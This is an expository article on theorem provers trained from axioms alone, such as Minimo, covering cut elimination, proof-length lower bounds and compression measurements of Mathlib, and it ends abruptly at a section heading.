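# Theorem provers trained from axioms alone, and what they show about the value of human mathematical libraries

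## What a bare-axiom prover is given and what it is denied

Automated theorem provers are programs built to find mathematical proofs. A formal prover writes each proof in an exact language, and a second program checks every step. Most of the strong recent systems learn from human-made textbooks, web pages, code and large collections of machine-checked mathematics. A smaller line of research builds bare-axiom provers, which use none of this material. They start from a handful of axioms and inference rules, make up their own statements, and learn by trying to prove them. A library-trained prover learns from human formal proofs or statements, usually after pretraining on human text and code.

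Comparing a prover trained from axioms alone with one that also has a human library can show how much of a prover's ability comes from the definitions and lemmas people have built up. The comparison only works if it is clear what each system receives, and explaining that requires defining some terms.

### Addition, built from zero

Two symbols generate all the natural numbers: a constant 0, and a function s, the successor, which turns each number into the next. So s(0) is 1 and s(s(0)) is 2. Addition then needs two equations:

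n + 0 = n

n + s(m) = s(n + m)

Axioms are statements that a system accepts without proof. In *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024) gave their bare-axiom prover, Minimo, two equations for addition, a similar pair for multiplication, and the principle of induction, by which a property holds for every number if it holds for 0 and holds for n + 1 whenever it holds for n.

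An inference rule produces new statements from old ones. One rule lets a proof replace equals by equals. This is enough to prove 1 + 1 = 2 in two steps: s(0) + s(0) equals s(s(0) + 0) by the second equation, and that equals s(s(0)) by the first equation. Another rule, modus ponens, derives B from A and "A implies B".

A definition gives a name to something the language can already express, as when "even" stands for "equal to m + m for some m". The border between axioms and definitions is not fixed, so a list of "axioms" can contain many definitions. Lean, for example, is a widely used proof assistant, a program in which people write formal proofs and the computer checks them. The textbook chapter *The Natural Numbers and Induction in Lean* explains that the two equations above are Lean's definition of addition, under the names add_zero and add_succ.

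Now consider 0 + n = n. It resembles the first equation, but that equation only covers a zero on the right. The proof is by induction on n. For n = 0, the first equation gives 0 + 0 = 0. Suppose 0 + k = k for some k. Then 0 + s(k) equals s(0 + k) by the second equation, which equals s(k) by the supposition. By induction, 0 + n = n for every n.

A lemma is a proved statement, stored under a name, that later proofs can use in one step. For example, the induction proof that a + b = b + a needs the lemmas 0 + a = a for its base case and s(b) + a = s(b + a) for its induction step. A prover that keeps no lemmas has to prove both by induction again inside every proof that relies on them.

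A formal library is a collection of machine-checked definitions, lemmas and theorems. Lean's main library is Mathlib. In December 2019 it had about 140,000 lines of code and 34,000 declarations, written by 73 contributors (The mathlib Community, 2020, *The Lean Mathematical Library*), and it has grown many times over since.

### Proofs as objects

Minimo searches for proofs in a small environment called Peano (distinct from Peano's axioms of arithmetic). Like Lean, Peano is based on dependent type theory, in which every expression has a type. For example, 0 has type nat, the type of natural numbers, and the successor function s has type nat → nat, the type of functions from natural numbers to natural numbers. Statements are also types, and a proof of a statement is an object of that type.

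The axiom n + 0 = n then works as a function. Given 0, it returns an object of type 0 + 0 = 0, which is a proof of that equation, and given 5, it returns an object of type 5 + 0 = 5. The type of the output depends on the value of the input, which is why such types are called "dependent". In the same way, a proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B, so modus ponens is just applying a function.

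This makes checking mechanical, because a proof is correct if the object has the right type. Lean's proof checker, called the kernel, checks the type, and according to *What is the kernel?* its designers keep it small so that people have less code to trust. Finding the object is the hard part. *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, by Avigad, de Moura and colleagues, treats finding a proof and verifying one as separate uses of a computer, and the provers discussed here learn only to find proofs.

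Types also help a system that has never seen a human theorem. A well-formed statement is an expression of type prop, the type of propositions, so a program can produce well-formed statements by following the typing rules, with no examples to copy. Most of these statements will be false or dull.

### Seven layers of human input

People can help a prover in at least seven ways, and a system described as learning "from scratch" may still receive several of them.

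| Human input | In the arithmetic example | Does a bare-axiom prover get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Axioms and inference rules | n + 0 = n; induction; replacing equals by equals | Yes |
| Definitions | "even", "prime" | Only those inside the axioms |
| Theorem statements | a + b = b + a, as a problem to attempt | No |
| Named lemmas | 0 + n = n, under a name that proofs can cite | No, though some systems store their own |
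| Proofs | The induction for 0 + n = n | No |
| Proof tactics | A program that simplifies both sides of an equation | No, beyond the basic steps of the environment |
| Ordinary text | A textbook chapter on arithmetic | No |

The barest example so far comes from Ota, Osa and Harada (2026), in *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System*. Their agent works in propositional logic, the logic of "not", "and", "or" and "implies". It starts with modus ponens and three axioms:

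A → (B → A)

(A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C))

(¬A → ¬B) → (B → A)

Ota and colleagues gave their agent no existing theorem library, corpus of proofs, natural-language training or set of training problems. They used human-written problems only to test it.

Even A → A takes five steps to prove from the axioms alone. The first axiom gives A → ((B → A) → A). The second gives (A → ((B → A) → A)) → ((A → (B → A)) → (A → A)). Applying modus ponens to these two gives (A → (B → A)) → (A → A). The first axiom also gives A → (B → A), and applying modus ponens again gives A → A.

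Other systems remove only some of the human input. Poesia and colleagues point out that TacticZero and rlCoP learn by reinforcement without human proofs but train on problems that people wrote. Systems that translate informal mathematics into formal language usually begin with human statements, and systems that look up lemmas need a library to search.

Definitions are the easiest part of a library to underrate because they look like abbreviations. Mathlib defines uniform spaces, for example, because the concept unifies theorems about topological groups with theorems about metric spaces. Someone had to study both theories and notice what they share before writing that definition. A prover given the definition gets the result of that work, even if it never sees a proof.

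### Why anyone would withhold them

Interest in bare-axiom provers is partly scientific, but it also comes from AI safety. Some proposals call for a system that is very good at mathematics or engineering and has little information about people. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) gives several reasons. If a system has no model of its human judges, their approval of a design is better evidence that the design is good, because the system could not have tailored it to please them. Manipulating people is also much easier with a good psychological model of them.

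Kumar and Garrabrant also raise difficulties with the idea. If someone did solve theorem proving without human models, it is not obvious how to turn that into a better future, and even abstract tasks leak a little information about the people who set them. A formal library such as Mathlib could do the same. It contains no psychology, but its names, groupings and choice of definitions reflect what a community of mathematicians finds useful. It is an open question whether a prover could learn anything important about its makers from this, but pretraining on web text surely leaks far more.

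*Squeezing foundations research assistance out of formal logic narrow AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sketches a plan for a model that starts from ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. People add definitions but no proofs. They define the gradient in terms of limits, limits in terms of epsilon and delta, and the real numbers as Dedekind cuts, continuing down to sets. The model trains by trying to prove or disprove random well-formed strings. With further definitions for how computer programs behave, people could ask the model for short programs that solve a toy problem and have many provable properties, then study the results for insight into AI design. The post bases its case for safety on the model having little information about human psychology, quantum physics or its own processor, but still warns strongly against running the programs with large amounts of computing power.

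This plan withholds the bottom five rows of the table but keeps many definitions, which also carry human information. Mathematicians took about two centuries to get from the early calculus to Dedekind's definition of the real numbers. If a prover could manage without such definitions, the plan could withhold them too. The plan would fail at its main purpose if a prover turned out to need human proofs or text.

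### The conjecture-and-prove loop

Random strings are a crude source of practice problems, so bare-axiom provers instead learn to choose better problems as they get better at solving them. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026) describe the general form of this loop in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*: the prover picks a statement, tries to prove it within a time limit, learns from the attempt, and decides which results to keep.

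In a typical version, one part of the system, the conjecturer, proposes statements, and another part, the prover, tries to prove them. A learned model called the policy guides the search by giving each possible next step a probability. When the search finds a proof, the policy trains on the proof's steps and gives similar steps a higher probability in future. The conjecturer also trains on the outcome, learning to propose statements that the current prover can only just prove, so the statements get harder as the prover improves.

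Early in training, most proof attempts fail, which would leave the prover little to learn from. Hindsight relabeling addresses this by treating a failed search as a successful proof of whatever it did reach. A search for a proof of 2 + 1 = 0 will never succeed, but it may derive 2 + 1 = 3 along the way, and training can then use those steps as a proof of that statement.

The same loop can run from different starting points. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, contrast Minimo, which starts with random weights, with STP, which starts with pretrained language models. Like Minimo, STP invents its own problems, but its models have already been trained on human text, so it is not a bare-axiom prover. Systems also differ in whether they reuse theorems. Minimo starts every new proof from the axioms, whereas the agent of Ota and colleagues adds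 some of its theorems to its list of available moves.

### Where the comparison with games breaks down

The loop comes largely from game-playing programs. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, given only the rules. McAllester (2020), in *MathZero, the Classification Problem, and Set-Theoretic Type Theory*, asked whether mathematics could have an equivalent, and answered that it would need an objective and a formal foundation to serve as the rules.

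A bare-axiom prover has foundations to work from, and a proof checker can determine whether a proof is correct as definitively as the rules of chess determine checkmate. The difficulty is choosing what to prove. The rules of chess define both the starting position and what counts as winning. In theorem proving, the starting position is a statement, and the axioms don't determine which statement to attempt.

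A prover can't pick out worthwhile statements by truth alone, because true statements are too easy to generate. Barkeshli and colleagues give a deliberately silly example in which a program starts with k statements and, in each round, joins every pair from the round before with "and". After j rounds there are roughly k^(2^j) new statements. Ten true statements give about 10^32 after five rounds, all true and none worth having. Rewarding a program for novelty has the same problem. Such a reward can teach it to explore a maze, but in mathematics only a few of the new statements it reaches are interesting.

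Researchers have proposed better objectives. McAllester proposes classification, in which the program is given a concept and must list its instances, counting two as the same if they share the same structure. For finite sets the answer is the natural numbers, since two finite sets have the same structure exactly when they have the same number of elements. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest, among other things, drawing equations in whole numbers from a fixed distribution and rewarding the program for solving them or showing that solving them is intrinsically hard. In both cases a person has decided what is interesting. Minimo rewards difficulty instead, which relies less on human judgment, but difficult statements need not be deep. Chen and Li note that conjecturers tend to drift towards artificially complicated statements, and cite both Minimo and STP.

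The games also had an opponent, so a chess player that started making pointless moves would lose. A conjecturer and a prover cooperate, so no opponent penalizes them for producing pointless mathematics.

### Three claims about libraries

"The structure of the library matters" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

It may mean that a prover needs a stock of lemmas and definitions, whoever made them. Evidence for this would be a prover that stopped improving when it had to begin every proof from the axioms, but kept improving on the same computing budget once it could store and reuse its own results. If more search or a better policy were enough for it to prove deep theorems without stored lemmas, that would be evidence against the idea.

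A stronger reading is that a prover needs the particular lemmas that humans chose. The cleanest test would run the same prover twice on the same budget, once with lemmas it had found for itself in an earlier run and once with the same number of human lemmas. A large and lasting advantage for the human lemmas would support this reading, and roughly equal results would count against it. In practice, the test theorems nearly always come from human textbooks, which favours the human lemmas because people developed the theorems and lemmas together. If a bare-axiom prover rediscovers familiar human lemmas, that suggests that humans chose well, but it is also evidence that people don't need to supply them.

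The claim may instead be about human proofs and text. This claim can be false even if the previous one is true, because a prover could depend on human definitions and still learn to prove theorems entirely by trial and error. The relevant experiments keep the definitions and statements but remove the proofs and prose. If a prover trained under those conditions performs as well as one that learned from human proofs, the claim is false for that area of mathematics. If it performs worse and extra computing does not close the gap, the claim is better supported. Pretrained language models are little use for this test because the web text they were trained on already includes a great many proofs, whatever their later training leaves out.

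## Why lemmas and definitions shorten proofs

In pure logic, a prover without lemmas can prove every theorem that a prover with lemmas can. Its proofs are longer, and logicians have worked out how much longer they can get.

### The cut rule

In 1935 the logician Gerhard Gentzen published a proof system for first-order logic, which adds "for all" and "there exists" to propositional logic. Each line of a proof is a sequent, written Γ ⊢ Δ. It means that if every statement in the list Γ holds, at least one statement in the list Δ holds. The cut rule does the job of a lemma. In the form that Buss (2012), in *Sharpened Lower Bounds for Cut Elimination*, gives, it goes from two sequents to one:

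from Γ ⊢ Δ, A and A, Γ ⊢ Δ, infer Γ ⊢ Δ

The first sequent amounts to a proof of the lemma A. In the second, the result follows with A as an extra assumption. A no longer appears in the conclusion.

Gentzen proved that the rule is never needed. His procedure, cut elimination, turns any proof into a cut-free one, which uses no intermediate lemmas. Roughly, it copies a lemma's proof into each place that uses the lemma and adapts the copy to the case at hand. If a proof uses "for every a, 0 + a = a" once for 3 and once for 7, the cut-free version contains separate proofs of 0 + 3 = 3 and 0 + 7 = 7.

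Cut-free proofs suit automated search because every formula in one is part of the final statement, perhaps with particular terms filled in, so the program never has to invent a statement. With a cut, it could introduce any statement. But Gentzen's theorem, which guarantees that cuts can be removed, covers only pure logic. Once a system has induction as a rule, some theorems have no proof built only from parts of the final statement, and the prover has to find a more general statement for which the induction works.

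### Ten lines that unfold to a thousand steps

The saving from reuse is easy to see in a chain of definitions, each of which applies the one before it twice:

add2(x) = s(s(x))

add4(x) = add2(add2(x))

add8(x) = add4(add4(x))

After n lines, the newest function stands for 2^n applications of the successor function s. Ten lines unfold to 1,024 applications and twenty lines to 1,048,576.

Suppose a property D holds for 0, and holds for x + 1 whenever it holds for x. The direct proof that D holds for 1,024 uses the second assumption 1,024 times. A prover with lemmas can first show that D passes from x to x + 2, using the assumption twice, then that it passes from x to x + 4, using the new lemma twice, and continue doubling until it reaches x + 1,024. This takes ten lemmas at two steps each, plus one step to apply the last lemma to 0, for a total of 21 steps instead of 1,024.

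*Algorithmic Introduction of Quantified Cuts* (2014) proves that a gap like this is unavoidable for one family of statements. Every cut-free proof (one without lemmas) of the nth statement has length greater than 2^n, while proofs with lemmas grow only in proportion to n. An algorithm produced the lemmas by taking a long cut-free proof, finding a compact grammar for the terms that the proof substitutes for variables, and building lemmas from the grammar. So a useful lemma doesn't have to come from a person. But the algorithm needs the long proof as input, so it works only where some prover has already found a proof without lemmas.

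### Towers of exponentials

Without lemmas, proofs can grow much faster than by doubling. *Lower bounds on Herbrand's theorem* (Statman, 1979) and *Lower bounds for lengthening of proofs after cut-elimination* (Orevkov, 1979) describe families of theorems for which no fixed stack of exponentials, such as 2^n or 2^(2^n), limits the growth in proof length when cuts, the steps that use lemmas, are removed. In Orevkov's family, the length of the proof with cuts grows only linearly. The sixth theorem has a proof of 253 sequents. Resolution, a standard method in automated provers that derives a contradiction from simple "or" statements, needs at least 10^19,200 of those statements to prove the same theorem.

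Buss's version of the construction shows where such savings come from. Let I(x) mean that counting up from 0 reaches x. The assumptions are I(0) and "I(x) implies I(x + 1)", and the proof may not use induction on I. Now define a ladder of properties:

φ₀(x) means I(x)

φᵢ₊₁(x) means that for every y, φᵢ(y) implies φᵢ(y + 2^x)

Each property holds for 0, and if it holds for x it holds for x + 1, because adding 2^x twice is the same as adding 2^(x+1) once. Setting y = 0 in the definition gives the lemma that φᵢ₊₁(x) implies φᵢ(2^x). Applying this lemma five times, starting from φ₅(0), gives φ₄(1), φ₃(2), φ₂(4), φ₁(16) and finally I(65,536). Starting from φ₆(0) instead would give I(2^65,536), where 2^65,536 is a number with almost 20,000 digits.

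Without intermediate lemmas, a proof that the property I holds for a target number must apply "I(x) implies I(x + 1)" separately to every smaller number. If the proof skipped some number m, the property I could be true up to m and false afterwards, so everything the proof assumed would hold while its conclusion failed. The proof therefore needs at least as many steps as the target number.

Buss also related the increase in proof length to the complexity of the lemmas. Let d be the depth to which connectives and quantifiers nest in the most complex lemma. Earlier work had shown that removing the lemmas by cut elimination lengthens a proof by at most a tower of about d exponentials. Buss proved that for some theorems the increase does reach a tower of height d minus a constant. Removing the ladder lengthens the proof so much because each rung is a more complex statement about the rung below,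 whereas the lemmas in the doubling example are all equally simple.

Logicians constructed these examples as worst cases, and the proofs of most theorems may grow far less. The penalty also depends on the rules of inference. *Proof Theory of Quantifier Shifts* (2026) covers systems with more liberal quantifier rules, in which some theorems have cut-free proofs that are shorter than Gentzen's cut-free proofs by more than any fixed stack of exponentials. In propositional logic, where the agent of Ota and colleagues works, losing lemmas lengthens proofs at most exponentially, because a proof can always check every combination of true and false. Barkeshli and colleagues list it as an open problem whether definitions, used as abbreviations in textbook propositional proofs, ever shorten them by more than a polynomial factor.

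The bounds also assume that the prover can't use intermediate lemmas even within a single proof. If a prover only loses its lemmas between proofs, as Minimo does, and its environment lets it state intermediate results, it can prove each lemma again, once, inside the new proof. In the doubling example, that takes 20 extra steps instead of a thousand, but the prover has to find all of them in a single search.

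### When lemmas are not enough

Some theorems call for a new concept as well. Ketland (2005), in *Some more curious inferences*, sets out an example that the philosopher George Boolos published in 1987 under the title "A Curious Inference". It concerns the positive whole numbers and has five premises:

f(n, 1) = s(1)

f(1, s(x)) = s(s(f(1, x)))

f(s(n), s(x)) = f(n, f(s(n), x))

D(1)

D(x) implies D(s(x))

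The conclusion is that D holds for f(5, 5). This is plainly true, since D holds for 1 and for every successor after it. But f grows very quickly. By the equations, f(1, x) is 2x, f(2, x) is 2^x, and f(3, x) is a stack of x twos, each the exponent of the one below. Then f(4, 3) is 65,536, and f(4, 4) is a stack of 65,536 twos.

Ketland explains in a mailing-list post that a first-order proof has to turn f(5, 5) into a numeral and then reach that numeral one successor at a time. Boolos estimated that any such proof has at least f(4, 4) symbols. His estimate was for a standard system that already permits intermediate statements, so first-order lemmas do not bring the proof below that length.

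Second-order logic, which also allows statements about sets, has a proof of less than a page. The proof defines a set N containing 1 and everything reached from 1 by repeatedly applying s. It shows that f(n, x) belongs to N whenever n and x do, so f(5, 5) is in N, and that D holds for every member of N. First-order logic cannot define that set. Kurt Gödel had noted the general effect in 1936. For any computable function, however fast it grows, moving arithmetic up one order of logic shortens infinitely many proofs by more than that function.

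Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2025) used software to find a proof of Boolos's inference in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant for higher-order logic. They first had to suggest one or two definitions by hand, and the software then found the rest of the proof automatically. Those definitions made a short proof possible.

More ordinary theorems show a smaller version of the effect. One example is that if 100 people each live in one of 99 houses, at least two of them share a house. Ketland estimates that a first-order proof of this without numbers, sets or functions would probably take more than 100 million symbols. The proof takes a few lines if it can use the general principle that a larger set cannot map into a smaller one without sending two elements to the same place.

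Definitions can hide as much length as lemmas do. Bourbaki, a group of mainly French mathematicians who wrote under one name, defined the number 1 in a footnote of their *Theory of Sets*. According to *The ineffable name of 1*, that definition expands to 4,523,659,424,929 symbols when every abbreviation is written out. In Peano's arithmetic, 1 is s(0). The length of an expanded expression therefore depends heavily on the choice of definitions, and may be a poor measure of the idea's difficulty.

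### What lemmas cost in a search

Every lemma a prover keeps adds an option at each step. If a prover has b possible steps at each point and the shortest proof has L steps, blind search tries about b^L sequences before it finds the proof.

Suppose a prover has 4 possible actions at each step and a proof takes 15 steps. There are then 4^15 possible sequences, about 1.07 billion. Adding 38 lemmas, as many as one self-taught agent learned, raises the number of actions to 42. If the lemmas shorten the proof to 5 steps, there are 42^5 sequences, about 131 million, which is roughly an eighth as many. If they shorten it only to 6 steps, there are about 5.5 billion, around five times as many as without lemmas.

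Adding lemmas reduces blind search only if the new proof length divided by the old is smaller than log(old number of actions) / log(new number of actions). In the illustration, the proof has to become about 2.7 times shorter. If the prover had started with 100 actions, cutting the proof from 15 steps to 14 would be enough to justify adding the same 38 lemmas. Blind search is impractical with a large library, since 100,000 lemmas give 10 billion possible sequences for even a two-step proof.

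A learned policy changes this calculation because it favors some options over others. If it always gives the correct next step a probability of one half, it needs about 2^6, or 64, attempts on average to produce a six-step proof and about 33,000 for a 15-step proof, whether there are 42 actions or 42,000. Lemmas help if they shorten proofs enough to offset the extra options, or if a policy can pick the right ones. Premise selection, the choice of which known lemmas to try at a given step, is a large part of what provers with big libraries have to learn.

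In a rough model by Barkeshli and colleagues, search time grows exponentially with the length of the shortest proof, even for a good policy, whose effective branching factor is not much above 1. The length of the longest proof within reach therefore grows only with the logarithm of the available computing. At an effective branching factor of 2, a thousand times more computing adds about ten steps.

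Better search methods help somewhat. Searching forwards from the axioms and backwards from the goal until the two searches meet takes roughly 2 × b^(L/2) sequences, which would reduce the 1.07 billion above to about 65,000. Finding every tenth step first and filling in the gaps later would cut the exponent to a tenth, and those intermediate steps are effectively lemmas. Barkeshli and colleagues conclude that the main way to overcome the barrier is to shorten the proofs themselves through abstraction.

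The doubling example shows how much a stored library could save. If the prover again starts with 4 basic actions, and each lemma it finds becomes a new action, then finding the ten lemmas in order, at two steps each, and applying the last one takes at most 819 sequences in total. If it has to find the same 21 steps in a single search, there are 4^21 possible sequences, or about 4.4 trillion. Without lemmas, there are 4^1,024, a number with 617 digits.

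But the 819 figure assumes that someone has told the prover which ten lemmas to look for. In a conjecture-and-prove loop, the conjecturer must choose them, and it can easily choose badly. Barkeshli and colleagues speculate that the time to find a useful abstraction grows in proportion to the size of the existing library and exponentially with the size of the abstraction. If so, nesting makes large abstractions practical to find, because each layer can be small and quick to find even when the whole stack is enormous once unfolded.

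### Human mathematics as the compressible part

*Compression Is All You Need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) argues that human mathematics is a vanishingly small part of formal mathematics, the set of all valid deductions, and that it is distinguished by its compressibility. People work where nested layers of definitions, lemmas and theorems make long arguments short. Elsewhere, the paper argues, no choice of definitions would help much. For example, under widely held assumptions in complexity theory, proving that no assignment of true and false satisfies a long, unstructured formula in propositional logic typically takes something close to checking every assignment.

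One model of how lemmas and definitions shorten proofs uses monoids. A monoid is a collection of objects with a way to join any two of them, as strings of letters join end to end. In this model, objects are built from a few primitive symbols, and a macro is a new name for some combination of primitives. The expansion function measures how much macros let a writer express with a budget of s symbols. It gives the largest r such that every object built from up to r primitives has a description of at most s symbols.

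In the commutative model, only the number of each primitive matters, not the order. With a single primitive, the objects are the natural numbers, written as tally marks. Place notation is the standard example of good naming. The number 9,999 takes 9,999 marks, but with names for ten, a hundred and a thousand it takes 36 symbols, nine of each size, and no smaller number needs more. Each further power of ten requires one new name and at most nine more symbols, and it multiplies the range by ten. In base b, the range covered by s symbols grows like b^(s/(b − 1)), so a sparse set of names gives exponential expansion. If every square number has a name, any natural number takes at most four symbols, because it is a sum of at most four squares. This requires far more names, about √r of them up to r.

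Naming shortens strings much less in the non-commutative model, where order matters as it does in a written proof. There are about 1.27 × 10^30 strings of 100 letters over a two-letter alphabet. With 1,000 names, sequences of ten symbols can represent at most 10^30 strings, which is too few to cover them all. Strings twice as long need about twice as many symbols. Aksenov and colleagues prove that the length up to which every string can be written with s symbols grows at most in proportion to s, even if the number of names of each length grows polynomially with that length. Faster growth requires exponentially many names. How much naming helps depends on how fast the number of objects grows with length. Aksenov and colleagues point out that this number grows only polynomially in some monoids where order matters, and that elements of these monoids can be compressed as well as the natural numbers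 can.

Proofs are strings in which order matters, so one would expect formal mathematics to behave like the second model. Aksenov and colleagues asked whether the mathematics people have written looks more like the first.

### Unfolding Mathlib

They tested this on Mathlib as it stood on 17 October 2025. They built a graph in which each definition, lemma or theorem points to everything it cites, then merged a few circular references, which left 463,661 entries. They measured each entry's wrapped length, which is the number of tokens in the Lean text as written, and its unwrapped length, which is the number of primitive terms left after replacing every name with its contents, all the way down. They also measured its depth, which is the length of the longest chain of citations from the entry to the primitives.

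Unwrapped length roughly doubled with each level of depth, or grew by about one bit per level, as in the chain of add functions. Median wrapped length barely changed, staying between roughly 50 and 120 tokens down to a depth of about 300. Each extra token of wrapped length went with about 0.4 more bits of unwrapped length. The longest entry, a result in algebraic geometry, unfolded to about 10^104 primitive terms. This is in line with the trend, since 300 exact doublings would give about 10^90.

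The next table compares these measurements with three of the models.

| Relation | Mathlib | Place notation | Strings with polynomially many names | Strings with exponentially many names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log of unwrapped length against depth | Straight line | Straight line | Almost no nesting | Straight line |
| Wrapped length against depth | Flat, perhaps rising slightly | Flat for the named powers; straight line for numbers in general | Almost no nesting | Quadratic |
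| Log of unwrapped length against wrapped length | Straight line | No relation for the named powers; straight line for numbers in general | Logarithmic | Square root |

Aksenov and colleagues conclude that Mathlib fits place notation but not the string models. They infer from this that human mathematics grows only polynomially, inside formal mathematics that grows exponentially.

How well the model fits depends on what Mathlib's entries correspond to. If they correspond to the named powers of ten, the model gets the first two rows right but predicts no relation in the third. If they correspond to numbers in general, it fits the third row but not the second. Aksenov and colleagues suggest that Mathlib is a mixture, but say they have not identified which entries correspond to the powers of ten. They found little compression when they used only definition-like entries, such as those that introduce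 types, which suggests that lemmas and theorems account for much of the compression.

The figure of 10^104 counts the full contents of a lemma again at every use, so it is not the size of the proof that a prover without a library would need. A single document that stated each lemma once need not be longer than Mathlib, which is roughly 50 million tokens if entries average about 100. There may also be much shorter direct proofs, since Mathlib's contributors often prove a general theorem and then apply it to a simple case. The wrapped length counts a tactic as one token however much work the computer does to carry it out, so some of the measured compression comes from proof automation.

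### Any library built for reuse would look like this

The larger difficulty is that any library people wrote for reuse would probably give much the same measurements, whether or not its contents were mathematically deep. Programmers and mathematicians break up long pieces of work, so entries stay short at every depth, as Aksenov and colleagues expect. Unwrapped length doubles with each level of depth whenever a typical entry uses the equivalent of two copies of something one level down.

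The measurements can rule out some models of how Mathlib is organised, but they cannot distinguish human mathematics from everything else that compresses. A library could start with any theorem T, define T₁ as "T and T", T₂ as "T₁ and T₁", and so on for 300 levels. Every entry would be equally short, and unwrapped length would at least double at each level. This library would be worthless, but it would match the first two rows of the table about as well as Mathlib does.

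Selection may also explain why human mathematics is compressible. People can only find and check arguments short enough to follow, so whatever they write down will be compressible even if a different kind of mind would find other parts of formal mathematics rewarding. Aksenov and colleagues acknowledge that Lean's type theory and the choices of its contributors helped shape the data.

None of this shows that the human choice of definitions is the only good one. To show that, someone would have to compare Mathlib with an alternative, such as a version rebuilt on different definitions or a library that a bare-axiom prover had written for itself. As a step in this direction, Aksenov and colleagues propose fixing the number of names and searching the citation graph for the set that makes the total text shortest, but they had not solved that problem.

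Barkeshli and colleagues expect that different reasoners will find different abstractions useful. Lean's library already contains many lemmas that a human reader would find too trivial to mention, while a two-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem might be enough for a very strong machine. They compare the history of mathematics to evolution, where natural law constrains the outcome but chance also affects it, and they leave open whether machines would develop comparable mathematics or something alien.

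If the compression theory is right, it may weaken the case for a human library. Compressibility would be a feature of the mathematics itself, so a prover that could detect it could use it to find good definitions without copying anyone's. The prover would still have to search for them, whereas a human library draws on a few thousand years of searching.

### How a machine might look for compressible mathematics

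Aksenov and colleagues offer two scores that an exploring program could compute. Reductive compression is an entry's unwrapped length divided by its wrapped length, so it is high where definitions shorten the entry a lot. Deductive compression is the length of the proof divided by the length of the statement, both with names in place, so short statements with long proofs score high.

Reductive and deductive compression can both give misleadingly high scores. One Mathlib entry on integrable functions would score very highly on reductive compression because its 9 tokens unfold to 2 × 10^54 primitives, but this is mostly because it applies a result that others had already proved. Deductive compression has trouble with theorems stating that a given formal system has no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than k symbols. A short expression can name an enormous k, but any proof of the theorem within a sufficiently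 rich system has a length of at least about √k, whatever definitions it uses. There is one such theorem for every k, and few people would care about most of them.

Aksenov and colleagues' remedy borrows from PageRank, the algorithm Google used to rank web pages. A random walker on the citation graph usually follows a citation but sometimes jumps to an entry with high compression scores. Entries the walker visits often are either highly compressed or support other entries that are. Aksenov and colleagues had not yet tested this ranking against mathematicians' judgments of what is interesting.

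Barkeshli and colleagues recommend that machine explorers keep measuring how compressible their surroundings are and move toward regions where compression is possible. They argue that even a machine a billion times faster than a person should do this, because it too could not complete a proof of 10^100 steps. A machine should also be selective about what it stores. One rule they discuss scores a new abstraction by how much it shortens the existing library, minus the length of the abstraction. The machine can then delete entries that have become redundant.

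They also set a harder test, in which an agent runs in a closed loop, adds its discoveries to its own library, and must keep making new and interesting ones for as long as it runs. As far as they knew in April 2026, no system had passed.

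## Minimo, which conjectures and proves from a fixed set of axioms

Minimo also runs in a closed loop, but it never adds a discovery to its library. Any improvement has to come from better search and better practice problems, so Minimo is a useful test of how much a prover can improve without stored lemmas.

The learned part of the system is a single Transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models. It has 8.45 million parameters, which is tiny for a language model. Poesia and colleagues start them at random values, so the network begins with no knowledge of mathematics or English. The network writes the conjectures. During proof search, it assigns a probability to each possible step and estimates whether a partly finished proof will succeed.

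### Conjectures that are always well formed

A language model writes one token (a symbol or a short piece of text) at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. A network with random parameters would almost never produce a meaningful statement this way. Minimo therefore uses constrained decoding, in which a separate program finds which tokens could legally come next, rules out the others, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

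The typing rules determine which choices are legal. The program starts with a gap that needs an expression of type prop, the type of propositions. Each choice fills a gap and may open new ones, whose types the program also knows. The table shows how one short conjecture is built, in a simplified notation that has one token per symbol and writes functions before their inputs.

| Written so far | Type needed next | Some legal choices | Choice |
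|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | prop | "for every number a", = | for every number a |
| for every a: | prop | "for every number b", = | = |
| for every a: = | nat | 0, s, +, ×, a | + |
| for every a: = + | nat | 0, s, +, ×, a | 0 |
| for every a: = + 0 | nat | 0, s, +, ×, a | a |
| for every a: = + 0 a | nat | 0, s, +, ×, a | a |

The last choice completes the conjecture, which in ordinary notation is 0 + a = a for every a. This is true, and proving it requires induction. An untrained network that chose evenly among the five number tokens would make these last four choices about once in 625 samples.

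If the last choice had been 0, the conjecture would have been 0 + a = 0 for every a, which is well formed but false. The typing rules guarantee only that a conjecture is well formed, so the network has to learn from experience which conjectures are likely to be true and worth trying to prove.

The process can also run forever, because choosing s always opens another gap that needs a number. Poesia and colleagues discard any attempt still unfinished after 150 tokens, which happens less than 10% of the time.

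In Peano, the same arrow expresses both "for every number a" and "if A, then". The conjecturer can therefore add assumptions to the front of a statement as easily as variables, which gives it many ways to make a statement longer.

### Searching for a proof

A state in Peano consists of the open goals and the objects built so far, which include numbers, assumptions and proofs of intermediate results. Peano lists a finite number of legal actions at every state. A forward action adds an object, for instance by using an equation to rewrite a statement the prover already has. A backward action replaces the goal with something that would be enough to prove it. If the goal is "A implies B", the intro action adds A as an assumption and makes B the new goal.

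Peano lists the actions, so the network only has to score them. Given a text description of the state, it computes how likely each action is as a continuation. Rescaling these likelihoods to add up to 1 gives the policy. To estimate the value of a state, the network compares the likelihoods of "1" and "0" as the next token, where 1 stands for a state that leads to a proof.

Minimo uses both outputs to guide Monte Carlo tree search, the method that AlphaZero used for board games. The search builds a tree of states with the original goal at its root. In each pass, it follows branches that the policy and value estimates favor, while giving some preference to rarely visited ones, and adds new states at the end of the path. It then uses the value estimate for the new states to update the scores of the states along that path. During training, each search stops after 1,000 such expansions.

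When a search succeeds, the actions on the path to the proof become training examples for the policy. The value estimate is trained on states from the part of the tree that completes the proof, labeled 1, and a random selection of other states, labeled 0. When a search fails, this procedure produces no examples.

### Difficulty as the probability of a proof

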